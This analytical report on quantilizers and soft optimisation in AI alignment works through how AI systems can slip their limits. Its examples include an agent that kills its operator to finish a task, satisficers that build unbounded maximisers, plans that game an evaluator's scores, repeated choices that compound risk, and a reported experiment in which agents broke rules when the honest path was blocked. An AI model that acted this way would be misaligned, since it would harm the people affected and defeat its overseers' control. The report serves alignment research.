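A limit on KL divergence protects people even less. A limit just loose enough to allow the same success rate would let the probability of the one-in-a-billion harm rise to about 33 per cent, compared with 0.05 per cent under the quantilizer.

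Two stock market examples show how this differs between a routine task and an unprecedented one. Suppose 40 per cent of traders make a small profit in a given month, and the owners of an AI want it to do so 80 per cent of the time. Then suppose they ask it to multiply their money a thousandfold in a month, which one trader in ten million manages, and want it to succeed half the time. The base probabilities of the two harms are invented and, for simplicity, the same for both tasks.

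| | Small profit | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base probability of success | 0.4 | 1 in 10 million |
| Required probability of success | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Largest possible q | 0.5 | 1 in 5 million |
| Ceiling on causing a crash (base probability 1 in 100 million) | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 20 |
| Ceiling on fraud (base probability 1 in 1,000) | 1 in 500 | No guarantee |

The AI becomes at most twice as dangerous as an ordinary trader when asked for the small profit, but could become five million times as dangerous when asked for the thousandfold gain. Fraud is the greater worry, because a trader who multiplies money a thousandfold in a month is probably much more likely than most to have cheated. A ranking by profit would then favour fraud, and the AI could achieve exactly what its owners asked for in a way they never meant.

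*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) describes the same tension for quantilizers built from language models. A model that writes one plan as a good person would is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in its base distribution. Drawing more samples and keeping the best makes both more likely. It also takes a lot of compute, since a 50% chance of drawing a one-in-a-million plan at least once requires about 700,000 samples. Jermyn suspects that developers would gain more from a larger model.

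Designers could also raise p by changing the base distribution. Asking the model for the plan of an *extremely capable* good person would make ambitious plans more common without reducing q. But h may rise too. Jermyn imagines the model playing a biologist who invents something very beneficial that also makes engineered pandemics easier. Nobody in this example has bad intentions, and the model has imitated a good scientist correctly.

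A commenter replied that quantilizers are for cases where the base distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering, and that in those cases they are safer than systems not built on such a distribution. This seems right and agrees with the calculation. But limiting quantilizers to those cases gives up much of what people hope to get from very capable AI, since a cure that no one has come close to finding needs a lot of filtering.

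### Where unspoken intentions come in

The limit contains no information about what the designers want. A q of 0.01 is the same limit whether the objective ranks patients' recovery or their death highest. Anything the designers left out of the objective has to reach the system some other way, which in a quantilizer is through the base distribution. Carey formalises this with an implicit reward that the agent could learn about only from human demonstrations.

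A thought experiment in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) shows what happens when the base distribution contains no information about people. Someone in a wheelchair watches a building burn with their mother inside. They have an Outcome Pump, a device that makes unlikely outcomes likely by resetting time unless a chosen outcome occurs. It can't process English, so they set it to favour futures in which their mother is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, away from the centre.

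The device has done what it was set to do. If its owner rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky argues that the owner could never finish adding such rules, because the owner also cares about the mother's health, her state of mind and much else. He concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote *Catastrophic Goodhart*, later objected that this overlooks base rates. People leave burning buildings alive far more often than explosions throw them out, so a device that only makes likely outcomes likelier should usually produce a rescue. He contrasted two wishes, and some invented probabilities show how much they differ.

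In the modest wish, the mother must be 100 metres away within twenty minutes, and the device resets 99.9 per cent of the futures in which she isn't. If firefighters would have managed this 30 per cent of the time, the device raises her chance of getting out to 99.8 per cent. The probability of an explosion rises only from one in a million to about three in a million. In the demanding wish, she must be 100 metres away within five seconds, and the device resets all but one in a million of the failures. No firefighter can move her that fast, and if only the explosion can, it happens half the time.

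Others replied that the device draws from everything physics allows, not from what people would expect. A tiny disturbance that starts a chain reaction might be more probable than a fire engine that comes five minutes early. If so, Kwa's reassurance fails even for fairly modest wishes. One participant sensibly concluded that the fault would then lie more with building a machine that samples from a bizarre distribution than with the wish.

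A quantilizer that drew its plans from firefighters would be much safer. Firefighters try to bring people out alive and without terrifying them, and they don't consider blowing up the building. Yudkowsky similarly argues that the wish sounds harmless because people never even think of the plans they would find most terrible. If the quantilizer picked from the 10% of firefighters' plans that took the mother furthest away, she might end up in a hospital across town, but she would probably be alive. So a wish doesn't have to include all of human morality if the plans come from people who already have it.

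A quantilizer can satisfy an unstated wish for things to carry on as usual, but it will usually fail to bring about a change that the designers wanted and left out. Suppose the family also wanted the dog saved, and firefighters usually leave pets behind. A quantilizer that ranked plans by the mother's distance would usually leave the dog too. When something the designers care about is unrelated to the ranking, selection leaves it at its ordinary level on average. That is far better than the result of hard optimisation, which drives every neglected feature to its lowest value in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but it is no improvement on the present.

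### Errors at the extremes and errors in the ordinary range

The proxy in Gans's example correctly ranks the two common answers, A above B. Its only error is ranking the rare output C first.

Suppose instead that the mistake is in the ordinary range and swaps the proxy scores of A and B. The proxy now ranks C first, then B, then A.

| q | True acceptability, original proxy | True acceptability, A and B swapped |
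|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With the swapped scores, every reduction in q down to 0.02 makes the answers worse, and the best setting is q = 1, at which the system ignores its objective. At q = 0.5, almost all the damage comes from B, an ordinary answer that is just worse than A, so there is no strange behaviour for a limit to prevent. The quantilizer works as designed but steers mildly in the wrong direction.

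Many real objectives may be wrong in this way. If a company rewards short support calls, a soft optimiser will also produce short calls, by handling them the way staff already handle their quicker ones. If those are usually the calls where the customer gives up, customers will be worse off. The company would notice within a day if a hard optimiser hung up on everyone, but a soft optimiser won't cause a catastrophe that makes the company reconsider the objective.

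Errors in the ordinary range are easier to find by testing. With the swapped scores, the proxy's correlation with true acceptability under the base distribution is about −0.99, which an engineer could discover from a few dozen ordinary outputs. The original proxy would pass the same test. People can therefore test the objective on ordinary behaviour, where they have plenty of examples, and rely on the limit on optimisation for the rare options that testing won't reach.

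This division works only if the testers can recognise what was meant. Suppose they rate a confident answer above a correct but hesitant one. They would then approve a proxy whose scores match theirs on ordinary answers, including the preference for confidence. Both the test and the objective would favour confidence, so softness would slow the loss of the correct answers the designers wanted, but would not stop it.

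### When most successful plans are harmful

On some tasks, successful plans may usually be harmful. *The murderous shortcut* (Kwa, 2024) points out that a quantilizer can't be safe on such tasks, because the best it can do is pick a random plan that meets the specification. The post describes a simple game in which this happens even though the harmful action starts out extremely rare.

In Kwa's example, an AI must build a Lego tower by placing a brick on each of N consecutive turns, with a human operator present. On each turn it places a normal brick with probability 1/4, places a wobbly brick with probability 1/4, and does nothing almost half the time. With probability 10⁻²⁰ it presses a button that kills the operator and also places a normal brick. The example assumes that safety training made this last action so rare. Kwa then considers only the runs in which the AI meets the specification,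 as a quantilizer that required success would.

In the first version of the game, either kind of brick will do. Killing the operator is then one more way to place a brick, and it happens in a tiny share of the successful runs. The operator is in serious danger only if the tower needs something like 10²⁰ bricks.

In the second version, the operator is clumsy and knocks over any tower that contains a wobbly brick. While the operator is alive, only the normal bricks help, which the AI places a quarter of the time. Once the operator is dead, wobbly bricks work too, so about half the AI's random actions succeed. Every remaining turn doubles the advantage of having killed the operator early. Among successful runs, the odds of a killing are approximately

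4 × 10⁻²⁰ × 2ᴺ to 1.

| Bricks in the tower | Chance that a successful run includes a killing |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005% |
| 60 | 4% |
| 65 | 60% |
| 70 | 98% |
| 75 | 99.9% |

For a tower of 1,000 bricks, safety training would have to reduce the AI's chance of pressing the button to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ per turn, which Kwa considers impossible. The result also holds if the operator knocks the tower over only some of the time, or if the AI can press the button only on the first turn.

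The rare-target calculation shows why a probability of 10⁻²⁰ isn't small enough. Over 75 turns, the chance that ordinary behaviour includes a killing is still less than one in a billion billion, but the chance of 75 normal bricks in a row is about one in 10⁴⁵. Because the intended result is so much rarer than the harm, the quantilizer's ceiling on harm is useless.

Kwa calls the game mostly interesting rather than directly concerning, since it leaves out human oversight and the way real AIs come up with plans. The weakest part of the example is that the AI chooses each brick independently, which makes consistent building exponentially rarer as the tower grows. A person who knows that the operator topples wobbly towers will instead use normal bricks throughout. If a quarter of ordinary runs followed that plan, and pressing the button were as rare as before, at most three in 10¹⁸ of the successful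 75-brick runs would include a killing.

There is a similar disagreement about real tasks. Rob Bensinger, whose view prompted Kwa's game, imagines choosing a plan at random from all those that would achieve something superhumanly ambitious, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain, with shorter plans more likely to be chosen. He argues that carrying out the plan would almost certainly kill everyone. He attributes the danger to the task itself, not to malice in the AI.

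The alignment researcher Alex Turner replies that any claim about what most successful plans are like must specify how the planner samples them. Preferring short plans is already an assumption about the AI, and an AI averse to lying would settle on different plans from one that hates people. In Turner's account, the task determines how much success a planner gives up by refusing dangerous plans, but whether it refuses them depends on the planner.

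Turner's argument is sound, and it is reassuring for tasks that people already do, because their plans are available to draw from. It helps less with a brain emulation, because no one has a stock of trustworthy complete plans for building one. The designers would have to get their base distribution from somewhere else, perhaps by combining ordinary steps in ways that no person has tried. Kwa's game models that situation better than it models building with Lego.

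Existing AI agents provide slight evidence that a shortage of honest options matters. AI Beat (2026) summarises an experiment that varied the circumstances in which agents could break rules to complete a task. Blocking the honest path raised the rate of rule-breaking by 15.7 percentage points, by far the largest effect, while emphasising the task's importance made almost no difference. The agents weren't quantilizers, so the figure can't be applied to quantilizers, but the effect is in the direction the calculation would predict.

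### Aiming at an evaluation

In the cases so far, the objective has been a flawed measure of the right thing. In 2022 Turner, working with Garrett Baker, argued that many proposals have a deeper fault, because they aim an agent at *evaluations* of its plans and expect it to care about what those evaluations were meant to measure.

Turner illustrates the difference with two versions of a boy who gets into trouble at school. In one, his mother somehow gets him to value working hard. In the other, she gets him to value plans that she would evaluate as hard work. At first both boys study. As the second boy gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unwittingly gives higher marks to plans that keep him near the gym. When he is cleverer still, he works out that a string of scribbles on a blackboard would make his model of her give a score of 10 million, when a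 good plan usually gets 8 or 9. The boy who values hard work has no reason to look for the scribbles, since drawing them isn't hard work.

Turner regards the mother's evaluation as a different target from hard work, not as a close but imperfect proxy for it. He points out that simplifying the goal doesn't help, because a sufficiently clever agent that wants a high mark for planting flowers will also find something that scores higher than planting flowers. The argument also applies when the evaluation is a formula inside the agent and there is no real examiner to tamper with. The fault appears when the agent searches all possible plans for the one with the highest value.

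Turner and Baker briefly considered whether quantilizing would help with an AI that is supposed to make diamonds, and were doubtful. They asked where the base distribution would come from and how anyone would choose q. They saw no reason to think that, if every possible plan were equally likely, any top fraction would be mostly plans that produce real diamonds.

Gillen replied that these questions have good answers. In his method, the base distribution imitates people and the measured reliability of the objective determines q, so the selected plans would produce as many diamonds as the designers' knowledge of diamonds allowed. He agreed that a uniform distribution over plans would be a poor choice.

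Gillen also guessed that Turner was only criticising agents that come close to maximising, and that the boy who values hard work behaves a bit like a soft optimiser. Turner rejected this, saying that the fault lies in the agent's aim of making a number high, and that an agent can be very good at achieving its goals without having that aim.

They are answering different questions, and both answers hold up. Suppose the second boy were a quantilizer that considered the plans pupils ordinarily make and picked one at random from the tenth his mother would rate highest. He would rarely draw the scribbles, because hardly any pupil plans to. Most of his plans would involve real work, perhaps with too much time near the gym. As Turner would insist, he still wouldn't care about work. He would do it because the ordinary plans his mother rates highly usually involve work. If that stopped being true,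 he would stop working without noticing that anything was wrong.

Other rules that sample in favour of high scores instead of taking the maximum may change very little. Under a common rule called softmax, the agent picks each plan with a probability proportional to exp(score/β). One commenter on Turner's argument pointed out that an AI with a flawed objective would still stay on almost every time under this rule if it expected a far higher score from staying on than from shutting down.

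To see why, suppose the boy has a million ordinary plans that score about 9, and one plan, the scribbles, that scores 10 million. To keep the chance of drawing the scribbles below one half, β has to be at least about 724,000. But then a plan that scores 9 is only about 1.000001 times as likely as one that scores 8, so he has practically no preference for good plans. If β is much smaller, he draws the scribbles nearly every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 and the same base probability for every plan would draw them about once in 100,000 times, because it uses the scores only to rank the plans.

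Turner's preferred remedy is to build agents that value the thing itself. Commenters asked how to do that, and Turner admitted to having no perfect method, though some people evidently do care about working hard, so such minds are possible. One commenter added that people with sincere values still talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies, even though they search far less than a very capable AI would. Training could also instil a slightly wrong value, such as a love of looking busy. The boy would then sincerely try to look busy, and limiting how hard he tried would not make him care about working hard.

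## Whether softness lasts through many steps, successors and competition

A pupil who picks one plan at random from the best tenth of what pupils ordinarily do will seldom do anything very strange. But an AI agent might make hundreds of such choices in a row, and a bound on the harm from one choice doesn't automatically apply to the whole series. The agent might also build another system with no limit on how hard it optimises, or its developers might relax the agent's own limit because a slightly less soft system earns more.

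### Ten small selections in a row

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and makes ten decisions a week, each by quantilizing with q = 0.1. At each decision, one option is to skip a safety check. Human operators skip each check 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Skipping scores highest on the proxy objective because it saves time. Skipping a few checks does no harm, since the others would reveal a fault, but skipping all ten causes an explosion.

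Human operators skip all ten about once in ten billion weeks, but the agent does so every week. Each decision stays within the ceiling because it makes no option more than ten times as likely. The factors multiply, though, so the whole sequence becomes 10¹⁰ times as likely. Ten selections of about 3.3 bits each add up to about 33 bits.

Taylor's original analysis of repeated choices assumed that the decisions are separate and that the damage from each adds up. If every skipped check did a small amount of damage regardless of the others, the agent would do at most ten times the ordinary damage at each decision, and therefore in total. This assumption suits a robot that parks ten cars for ten different owners, but it fits a plan poorly because the steps of a plan work together.

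The agent could instead rank whole sequences of decisions and pick one at random from the top tenth. No sequence, including the one that ends in an explosion, would be more than ten times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. The drawback is weaker selection. Suppose the ten decisions contribute independently to the proxy score, and each contribution follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in ordinary behaviour.

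| What the agent quantilizes | Most that any sequence's probability can grow | Average total score |
|---|---|---|
| Each decision, q = 0.1 | 10 billion times | 17.5 |
| Each decision, q = 0.79 | 10 times | 3.6 |
| Whole sequences, q = 0.1 | 10 times | 5.5 |

To stay within the tenfold cap, an agent that quantilizes each decision separately can discard no more than about the worst fifth of its options each time. With a hundred decisions, it could discard only the worst 2 per cent. Quantilizing whole sequences gets a better score under the same cap, but there may be far too many sequences to rank, and the agent has to react to events as they happen.

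### Limiting the time spent in each situation

In 2018 Kosoy published quantilal control, a method that applies the limit to an agent acting over many steps. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the agent is in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent picks an action, moves to a new state with known probabilities, and collects a reward that depends on the state. Later rewards count for less.

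The designers supply a reference policy, which serves as the base distribution. They assume that the stated reward leaves out a penalty that also depends on the state, and that this penalty is at most η on average under the reference policy. An imaginary opponent then distributes the penalty among the states as harmfully as possible. The opponent's best choice is to put all of it on the state that the agent visits most often relative to the reference policy. The agent therefore chooses the policy that maximises

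average reward − η × (largest ratio of the agent's time in a state to the reference policy's time there).

Suppose human van drivers spend 10 per cent of their time on a back road (reward 1) and the rest on a main road (reward 0). A van that always used the back road would be there ten times as much as people are. If η is 0.05, this policy is worth at least 1 − (10 × 0.05) = 0.5, while driving as people do is worth at least 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, so the van always takes the back road. If η is 0.2, these lower bounds fall to −1 and −0.1, so the van drives as people do.

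This method also works for the chemical plant if the state includes the number of checks skipped so far. Under the reference policy, the state with ten skipped checks is extremely rare, so a policy that reached it every week would incur an enormous penalty. Without that count, the method can't detect the problem. Designers can add more history to the state, but the number of states grows quickly. Recording which of ten checks the agent has skipped takes 1,024 states.

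Kosoy proved that a best policy exists and that it needs to know only the current state and the step number, or just the current state if rewards are discounted at a constant rate. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may need to randomise. It can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

That result is encouraging for small environments, but the algorithm needs a complete list of states and the exact probabilities of moving between them. Nobody could provide these for an economy or even a large office. Kosoy deferred the cases where the agent doesn't know the environment in advance or can only partly observe it.

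### Building a plan piece by piece

Gillen's 2023 proposal keeps the limit on whole plans but has the agent choose a plan one piece at a time. The agent starts from the distribution over complete plans that it ought to sample from. It picks the first piece with the probability that piece has under this distribution, then picks each later piece with its probability given the pieces already chosen. If these probabilities are exact, every plan is as likely as if the agent had sampled it whole.

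For example, suppose people travel to a city and back, choosing car or train at random for each leg, so that each of the four combinations has a probability of 25 per cent. The proxy ranks the car both ways first and the train both ways second, because the other two combinations leave a car in the wrong place or require one that isn't there. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 keeps the top two plans. It chooses the outward leg at random and then returns the same way, which makes each of these plans twice as likely as before. An agent that applied q = 0.5 to each leg separately would choose the car both times, making that plan four times as likely.

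A planner can develop the parts of a plan in any convenient order. It might start with the goal, work out what has to be true shortly before it, and then fill in the earlier steps.

The probability of the first piece depends on how many good plans begin with it, so the agent needs an accurate model of complete plans. Small errors can build up. If the model overestimates the probability of a plan's next piece by 20 per cent at each of fifty steps, the whole plan becomes about 9,000 times too likely. A commenter on Gillen's post suspected that exact ways of splitting up the space of plans would be rare. Gillen thought engineers could write such a planner by hand for low or medium levels of optimisation, but a more capable one might have to learn soft planning through training. The guarantee would then depend on whether the planner had learned soft planning correctly.

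### Satisficers that build maximisers

Even a limit on whole plans might not last if one of the plans is to build a system without a limit. Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that satisficers are especially prone to this. His example is a satisficer that needs an expected total of nine paperclips, and is therefore content once it is 90 per cent sure of having ten. The argument goes as follows:

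1. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected number of paperclips, whereas a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one.
2. So a maximiser can be expected to make at least as many paperclips as a satisficer in the same position.
3. If the satisficer has some strategy that would reach its threshold, turning itself into a maximiser would also reach it.
4. Where the strategy is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, becoming a maximiser is the easier way to succeed.

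An exception is a world in which others punish agents for being maximisers. An obvious objection is that a satisficer whose expected total is already high enough has no reason to change. But a commenter came up with a case in which only rewriting will do. Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because they meet her threshold. Her expected total is therefore

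½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is too low. If she becomes a maximiser before the toss, she will hold out for ten, and her expected total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

Sally could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a complete strategy at the start and sticking to it. She would still have to refuse the nine paperclips, as a maximiser would. But when several strategies reached the threshold, she could use her own rule to choose among them, so she wouldn't always act like a maximiser.

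Another commenter thought Armstrong had described satisficers unfairly, and that the satisfaction should be part of what the agent values. If paperclips beyond the ninth are worthless to Sally, she has no reason to prefer ten. Armstrong replied that such an agent is a maximiser with a ceiling on its utility, and it can still go to extremes to make success slightly more certain.

In most cases, it is too strong to say that a satisficer "wants" to become a maximiser. Yudkowsky distinguishes between an agent approving of its own way of choosing and preferring it to others. A satisficer approves of its method, since building another satisficer is acceptable by its own rule. But building a maximiser may be acceptable too, so the satisficer has no preference for staying as it is and isn't reflectively stable. By 2015 Armstrong had come to a similar view, that the real problem with satisficers is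 that their behaviour is undefined. Whether a satisficer builds a maximiser depends on how it breaks ties between acceptable options.

The new system doesn't have to replace the old one. A satisficer might set up a helper that gathers resources, then stop when it reaches its own threshold while the helper continues. An upper limit on the target, as in the SatisfIA designs, rules out a helper that makes too many paperclips, but still allows one that takes extreme measures to keep the number within the permitted range.

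### What a quantilizer passes on

A quantilizer has more protection against building a maximiser than a satisficer, which has no cap on how likely it is to do so. Building a maximiser is an action like any other, so the probability that a quantilizer does it is at most 1/q times the probability under its base distribution.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. If proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages 0.95, while a successor that always took the best option would score 1. A plan to build such a successor therefore ranks near the top, and only the plan's rarity in ordinary behaviour makes the quantilizer unlikely to choose it.

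How rarely a quantilizer chooses a plan that creates a powerful optimiser depends on the base distribution. If one in 1,000 ordinary plans creates one and all of these plans rank highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses such a plan 10 per cent of the time. With q = 0.001, it always does. People already use optimising software for many problems, such as circuit layout, so a base distribution that imitates them would include plenty of plans that use optimisers, most of them harmless. Knowing that people would do something similar is not enough to separate the dangerous plans from the rest.

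In January 2023, Gillen's best guess at a remedy was to penalise policies that gain much more power than a quantilizer would normally have. That would be an impact penalty, an approach he otherwise regarded as treating a symptom.

### Can an agent have a reason to stay random?

A commenter on Gillen's post mentioned forthcoming work by Alex Appel on quantilizers that would be reflectively stable. Appel published it under the name Diffractor as *infrafunctions and robust optimization*, with the proofs in a companion post, *Infrafunctions Proofs*.

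Appel begins with a reason to expect that softness will not last. If an agent has a single utility function, a random mixture of options can be optimal only if every option in it is optimal. An agent that can rewrite itself therefore has an incentive to remove its own randomness, which threatens every safety method that relies on sampling.

The incentive disappears if the agent has a set of possible utility functions and judges each way of choosing by whichever function gives it the lowest average. Appel calls this kind of objective an infrafunction. Suppose the set has two functions. Option A is worth 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and option B is the reverse. Always choosing A has a worst case of 0, and so does always choosing B, but tossing a coin averages 0.5 on both functions, so the agent has a reason to keep choosing at random.

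Quantilizing fits this framework because a limit on the proxy's average error, as in the simpler version of Gillen's method, defines such a set. Appel shows that other measures of error lead to other rules. If the limit applies to the average squared error, the agent weights each option by how far its score exceeds a threshold, much as under a χ² penalty. If it applies to the largest error, the agent maximises among the options with nonzero base probability.

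Appel also proved a consistency theorem, which shows that the agent can update its infrafunction as events unfold so that, judged from the start, switching to any other objective would do no better. The agent never gains by replacing its set of possible utility functions with just one of them. But the correct update depends on what the agent would have done if events had gone differently. A utility function that does well in those other cases needs less attention in this one, so the agent must keep track of its plans for situations that never occurred.

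The theorem disproves the claim that a self-improving agent must always abandon randomness, but its implications for a quantilizer that imitates people are less clear. A commenter argued that most of the difficulty lies in establishing the limit on average error. If that limit holds, an ordinary quantilizer that chooses one policy at the start is already stable in the sense that matters, because any policy that builds a disastrous optimiser must be very rare in the base distribution. Otherwise, the average error would exceed the limit. But simple base distributions don't clearly separate policies that build optimisers from those that don't, so the limit may not hold.

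This objection seems right, and the same commenter thought that infrafunctions could help answer it. Designers could draw simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and have the agent assume that anything beyond them might be terrible. The agent would then avoid creating a helper that was likely to cross the boundaries, even if it did not recognise the helper as an optimiser. But the agent would also have a reason to stop people from doing anything that led to unfamiliar situations.

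### Recursive quantilizers

In 2018, Demski proposed a different approach, in which quantilizers choose the systems that set up the next quantilizers. *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020) gave a fuller design. He wanted a system that could learn from imperfect human feedback, including feedback about how it reasons, without treating any fixed objective as perfect.

1. People provide a base distribution over question-answering systems and an initial way of scoring them. A quantilizer uses these to produce a new distribution over systems.
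2. Two systems drawn independently from the new distribution take over the people's part. One proposes a safe base distribution and the other proposes a way of scoring.
3. A quantilizer uses the two proposals to produce the next distribution.
4. The process repeats until another round makes no difference.

In a practical version, developers would train a less compute-intensive model after each round to imitate the latest distribution. No system scores itself. Human feedback fully determines the first round, but in later rounds it can be interpreted less literally, for instance by recognising a rater's mistake.

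Repetition is again the problem. If the base distribution has a one in a million chance of a catastrophe and each round uses q = 0.1, the simplest bound on the risk grows tenfold each round and guarantees nothing after six. Demski suggested that each round might recognise catastrophes better than the last and so add less risk. If the first round added a risk of one in 1,000 and each later round added half as much as the one before, the total would stay below two in 1,000. But he couldn't show that the improvement would be large enough, and each round's estimate of the risk comes from earlier systems that might be wrong.

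A poor scoring method chosen by chance can select a poor system, which then sets up the next round, and the design does not guarantee that the error will be corrected. Many sets of values may also be equally coherent and equally good at preserving themselves, when people intended only one of them. The chance of landing on a wrong one might then exceed q, and the ceiling on harm would give no protection.

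Demski suggested sampling only systems close to the current one and stopping when a new round brought no improvement. Closeness is hard to define, because a system could give almost the same answers as the current one and still differ in the one answer that reverses its values a few rounds later. He came to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point for the project.

### The temptation to loosen the limit

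Even if an agent never tries to escape its limit, its developers may profit from relaxing it. A commenter on Gillen's post observed that developers will always be tempted to let an agent optimise a little harder. Each change does little damage, and they may realise only afterwards that they have gone too far. In Gans's example, halving q from 0.5 lowers true acceptability by only 0.02, but the fourth successive halving lowers it by 0.16, and the proxy score rises every time.

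Gillen replied that q should be a little less tempting to interfere with if it is derived from measured uncertainty than if it is picked by hand. In the simpler version of his method, halving q requires evidence that the proxy's average error is only a quarter as large. If the average error stays at 0.02, lowering q from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the average proxy score from 0.9 to 0.95 but lowers the guaranteed value from 0.8 to 0.75.

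This gives a safety team something definite to cite, but Gillen conceded that his version would still limit capabilities in a way that people would be tempted to bypass. Developers under pressure could also bias the measurement by testing the proxy on easier cases or choosing raters who rarely object. The limit would be harder to dismiss if the people who measured the error had nothing to gain from finding a small one.

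The temptation to optimise harder depends on how much performance softness gives up. Few companies would accept the loss of reward that Karwowski and colleagues measured for early stopping, at least for an ordinary product. The ceilings that Aouad and colleagues derived in 2026 are more encouraging for language models, because a developer with little data loses little by reducing a large KL allowance. Both results concern simplified settings, and the losses could be quite different for an agent that has to carry out months of work.

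Quantilizing by repeated sampling also takes computing power. Jermyn counts this against it in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, because each extra bit of optimisation doubles the number of samples needed. In December 2024, the *Quantilization* entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this research appeared, still described the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

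A commenter on Jermyn's post suggested avoiding repeated sampling by training a student model on the selected answers, so that it produces similar ones at the first attempt. Another described repeatedly feeding a model's outputs back into its training so that its standard for a good result gradually rises, and hoped, but wasn't sure, that this might be safer than asking for superhuman work directly. Jermyn didn't find this very comforting, because there could be a continuous path from an average person to a very dangerous model.

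Repeated training of this kind would take little compute, since a round that keeps the top tenth needs only ten samples for each answer it keeps. If each student copied its training data perfectly, ten rounds would produce a quantilizer with a q of one in ten billion, although nobody set q below 0.1 in any round.

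## What soft optimisation means for the choice of a target

Even if a system stays soft despite its developers' temptation to loosen the limit, they still have to give it a target. If the limit is strict enough, they might hope that a mediocre target will do, because the system will never pursue it very hard.

This hope is partly justified, because a quantilizer's limit on harm doesn't depend on the objective. It holds even for a system that favours plans that cause more suffering. For rare catastrophes, the choice of target therefore matters much less than it does under hard optimisation.

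The choice of target still matters a great deal for common outcomes. Suppose two quantilizers run care homes by choosing among the things managers ordinarily do. One ranks these options by the residents' comfort and the other by their discomfort. If comfort follows a bell curve, their average results are 3.5 standard deviations apart at q = 0.1, 1.6 at q = 0.5 and 0.4 at q = 0.9. The gap disappears only at q = 1, when the target has no effect.

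In *Another view of quantilizers*, a quantilizer treats its objective as an estimate of true utility that tends to be accurate on average for ordinary behaviour. An objective that ranks discomfort highest doesn't meet that condition. The ceiling still limits how often the second system burns down a care home, but nothing makes its everyday choices good.

### What people would want if they knew more

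An alignment target is the goal that an autonomous AI would serve if its designers succeeded technically. The best-known candidate is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. An AI with this target would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought more, and then act on that.

People might still disagree after all that thinking. A 2016 Arbital entry describes a version in which an imaginary parliament settles the disagreements. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested this idea in 2009 for another purpose. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate and then vote on what the AI should do. They must negotiate as if one vote, drawn by lottery, would decide the outcome, although no lottery takes place. Without this rule, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

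Thomas Cederborg, who studies alignment targets, found that the rule gives extra influence to people who value harming others. Suppose 99 people out of 100 want a good future, which is worth 1 to each of them. The last person is a fanatic who sincerely believes that the other 99 deserve a terrible punishment. Without a deal, the delegates must assume a 1 per cent chance that the fanatic gets his way.

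| Value of the fanatic's preferred outcome to each of the others | Their expected value without a deal |
|---|---|
| −10 | 0.89 |
| −100 | −0.01 |
| −1,000 | −9.01 |

The other delegates will accept any certain outcome worth more to them than the figure on the right. In the last row, they would all vote for a lesser punishment worth −9 to everyone they represent. The fanatic's delegate will agree if the fanatic values the lesser punishment at more than a hundredth of the full one. The fanatic therefore gets a better deal when his wish is crueller, even though he has one vote in every row.

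Yudkowsky accepted the criticism. His own example, in which 1 per cent of people could claim the entire future in return for not creating a hell, matches the middle row. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

Rarity gives little protection against true fanatics, contrary to what some readers thought, because a wish ten times as cruel makes up for having a tenth as many votes. Some readers thought that nobody would want eternal punishment after enough reflection. That may be right, but nobody can check it before building the AI. Cederborg proposes counting a preference about a person only if it expresses concern for her well-being or she would approve of including it. He considers giving people this kind of influence necessary for a safe target, but far from sufficient.

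Cederborg doesn't discuss using a quantilizer with the parliamentary target, so the reasoning here is this report's own. A quantilizer that chose among the laws governments ordinarily pass, and ranked them by the parliament's verdict, would almost never set up a hell. It would favour the more punitive laws against unbelievers that some governments do pass, so the result would be a familiar kind of persecution instead of a catastrophe.

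### Is every target only a proxy?

In 2024 Cederborg discussed CEV online with Vladimir Nesov, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong. Nesov argued that any formulation of a target that people can debate in this way is only a proxy, so it would be a mistake to strongly optimise it or a slightly better version. In his view, a sensible process would keep improving the formulation and never optimise harder than the accuracy of the current formulation justified. To protect individuals, he suggested boundaries within which each person's own values would count for more.

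Cederborg replied with the case of Bob, who is convinced that an AI should reduce suffering. Whenever someone shows that a definition of suffering would lead the AI to kill everyone, Bob says the definition must be a bad proxy and looks for a better one. But every reasonable definition has the same result, because a universe without life contains no suffering. Bob's mistake is the goal itself, and he can't discover this if he blames every bad result on the definition. Cederborg thought CEV had a flaw of this kind too, since an AI that does what a group wants may be very bad for the individuals in it.

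He also argued that any safety measure might fail, including one meant to give the designers a second chance, and that a measure they can add to every target, such as an off switch, does little to help them choose between targets.

Part of the disagreement was over what "something like CEV" meant. Nesov used it for any provisional answer to what an AI should aim at, so a fatal flaw in one answer was a reason to look for another. Cederborg meant the specific idea of carrying out humanity's extrapolated wishes. He claimed that every version of that idea would be worse than extinction for almost any individual, which goes well beyond what the parliamentary example shows. Whether this is true depends on how many people would still want to hurt others after reflection, and on how the AI combined everyone's wishes.

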